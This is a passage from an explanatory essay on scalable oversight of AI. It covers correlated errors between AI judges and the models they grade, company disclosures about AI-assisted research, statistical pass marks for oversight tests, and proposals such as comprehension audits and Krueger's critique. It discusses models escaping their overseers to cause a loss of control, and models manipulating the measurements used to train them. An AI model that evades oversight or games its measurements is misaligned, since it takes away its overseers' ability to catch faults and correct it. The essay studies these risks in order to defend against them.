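The savings shrink further when the judge and the model tend to be wrong on the same questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Error consistency measures how far they exceed that:

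(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the model and the judge are both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, the result is 0.67. They share 70 of the model's 100 mistakes instead of 10, so the judge approves 70 wrong answers and rejects 30. The judge's accuracy is still 90%, but each correct label is worth only about 1.1.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to also account for whether models give different wrong answers and how confident each model is. They then used nine open models released in 2024 as judges to mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct,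 and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

More capable judges and models resemble each other partly because they both get more questions right. When Goel and colleagues allowed for this, the judges' preference for similar models weakened but remained for all nine judges. Using a judge from another company is therefore a sensible but incomplete precaution. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the precaution may help less over time.

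This bias also undermines the method of judging only the items two systems disagree on. Cormack and Kołcz could rank spam filters with a mediocre judge as long as its mistakes didn't favour either filter, but a judge that resembles one of the two systems will favour it.

### What companies document

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is no documented case of frontier AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. Taken broadly, this claim conflicts with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of using AI code reviewers, a form of AI critique, every day.

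The statement is more plausible if it refers to debate, or to producing the labels that train a released model. The studies of debate and CriticGPT were experiments and don't show that a company trains a released model this way. But a company may use a method without publishing anything about it, so the absence of documents is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Companies publish how much they rely on AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completes most of a task and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work without understanding it. They also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how high such figures would have to be before it limited the use of AI.

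Two OpenAI researchers have described the difficulty openly, though in personal remarks rather than company policy. Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. The other, who posts as roon, wrote that there was really no choice but to have one copy of the company's GPT-6 Astra model read another copy's output. A copy of the same model is the extreme case of a judge that shares the model's mistakes.

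Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-written work may overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so the count alone doesn't show that reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

### Setting the pass mark

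The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, and the standard should be stricter when a missed fault could do more harm. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core.

Such limits need very large tests. If oversight succeeds in every one of n independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

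3 / n

Showing that fewer than 1% of dangerous faults get through takes about 300 trials without a miss, and showing that fewer than one in 10,000 do takes about 30,000. An experiment with 100 questions can show that a method is promising, but not that it is safe for work in which one missed fault would be a disaster.

Small risks also add up when a company has to repeat the check. If each new model has a probability p of getting past its overseers and causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after k models is

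(1 − p)^k

At 1% per model, this falls to one half after 69 models. A company that introduces a new model every three months would reach that point in about 17 years. At 10% per model, it would take about 20 months.

The pass mark can be lower for less drastic risks. Suppose a mail provider wants to train its filter on the verdicts of labellers who use an AI helper. It could test them on 1,000 payment requests that the named companies have confirmed as genuine or forged, and require them to be more accurate on each kind than either the helper alone or labellers without it. It could also require that they overrule the helper in most cases where it is wrong, and that they are right about 99% of the time when they say they are 99% sure.

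The provider could then plant forgeries written by the strongest model it can obtain and require the labellers to catch 90% of them. Real forgeries may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this threshold should be higher than the catch rate the provider needs in practice. Failing any one of these requirements should mean failing the whole test, since a good average could hide a type of forgery that no labeller catches.

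If the oversight passes the test, the provider can start relying on it, but should keep confirming a random sample of requests, because scammers, labellers and the helper will all change. The provider should repeat the whole test whenever it replaces the helper or sees a new kind of forgery.

### What to do when the oversight fails

A system can sometimes stay in use after its oversight fails a test. If the labellers fail only on forgeries that imitate a supplier, the provider can stop training on those labels and phone suppliers instead. A company whose engineers can't reliably check an AI agent's code can restrict the agent to smaller changes, keep it away from systems where a mistake would do serious harm, or go back to an older model that the engineers can supervise.

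Bodkin and colleagues propose a rule that would stop work automatically. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research, and the people responsible must explain it without AI help. They have to understand the design and what the code does, but not how a model's internals produce its behaviour, which nobody in the field can fully explain. If they fail, they must pause that work and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

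The proposal sets a clear condition for stopping, which figures on AI use don't provide. But an audit tests whether people understand the work, and people can understand a design thoroughly and still miss a flaw in it. The audit would therefore have to be used alongside planted faults and independent checks.

Another response is to avoid building systems for work that people can't judge, as David Krueger argues in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. Discussions of scalable oversight often use the example of an AI system that runs a company. Krueger thinks developers shouldn't aim to build one, but to make AI systems reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge without AI help, or with only conventional tools. He hopes for broad agreement against anything more ambitious.

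His main objection to scalable oversight is that its argument for safety may be circular. The new system is supposed to be safe because people checked it with help from a safe assistant, but nobody has yet shown how to build the safe assistant. Nested oversight has the same problem, since every step relies on the first overseer being trustworthy.

Krueger does see a use for AI-assisted judgments as a second filter. People would judge a system once without AI help and once with it, and developers would release it only if people judged it safe both times. Suppose unaided judges miss 30% of dangerous systems and assisted judges miss 10%. If their misses are independent, only 3% of dangerous systems pass both filters. If the assisted judges miss only systems that the unaided judges also miss, 10% pass, the same as with assisted judgment alone. Either way, developers would also reject more safe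 systems.

One commenter on Krueger's post objects that the danger comes from a system's capability, whatever job people give it. If companies keep building more capable models and train them only on measurable results, the models may become very good at manipulating the measurements. In that case, the commenter argues, it would be better to stop building such capable models than to stop trying to supervise them on difficult tasks. Krueger answers that the two aims need not conflict, because both depend on people being worried and coordinated enough to hold back. Others in the discussion doubt that restraint by safety researchers would change much, since companies have strong incentives to train models beyond human level anyway.

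The objection is strong because refusing to give a model a job doesn't remove its ability to do harm. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models the companies had not released. A company that follows Krueger's advice would therefore have to apply its pass mark before staff start using a model internally, and keep any model that fails switched off for that work.
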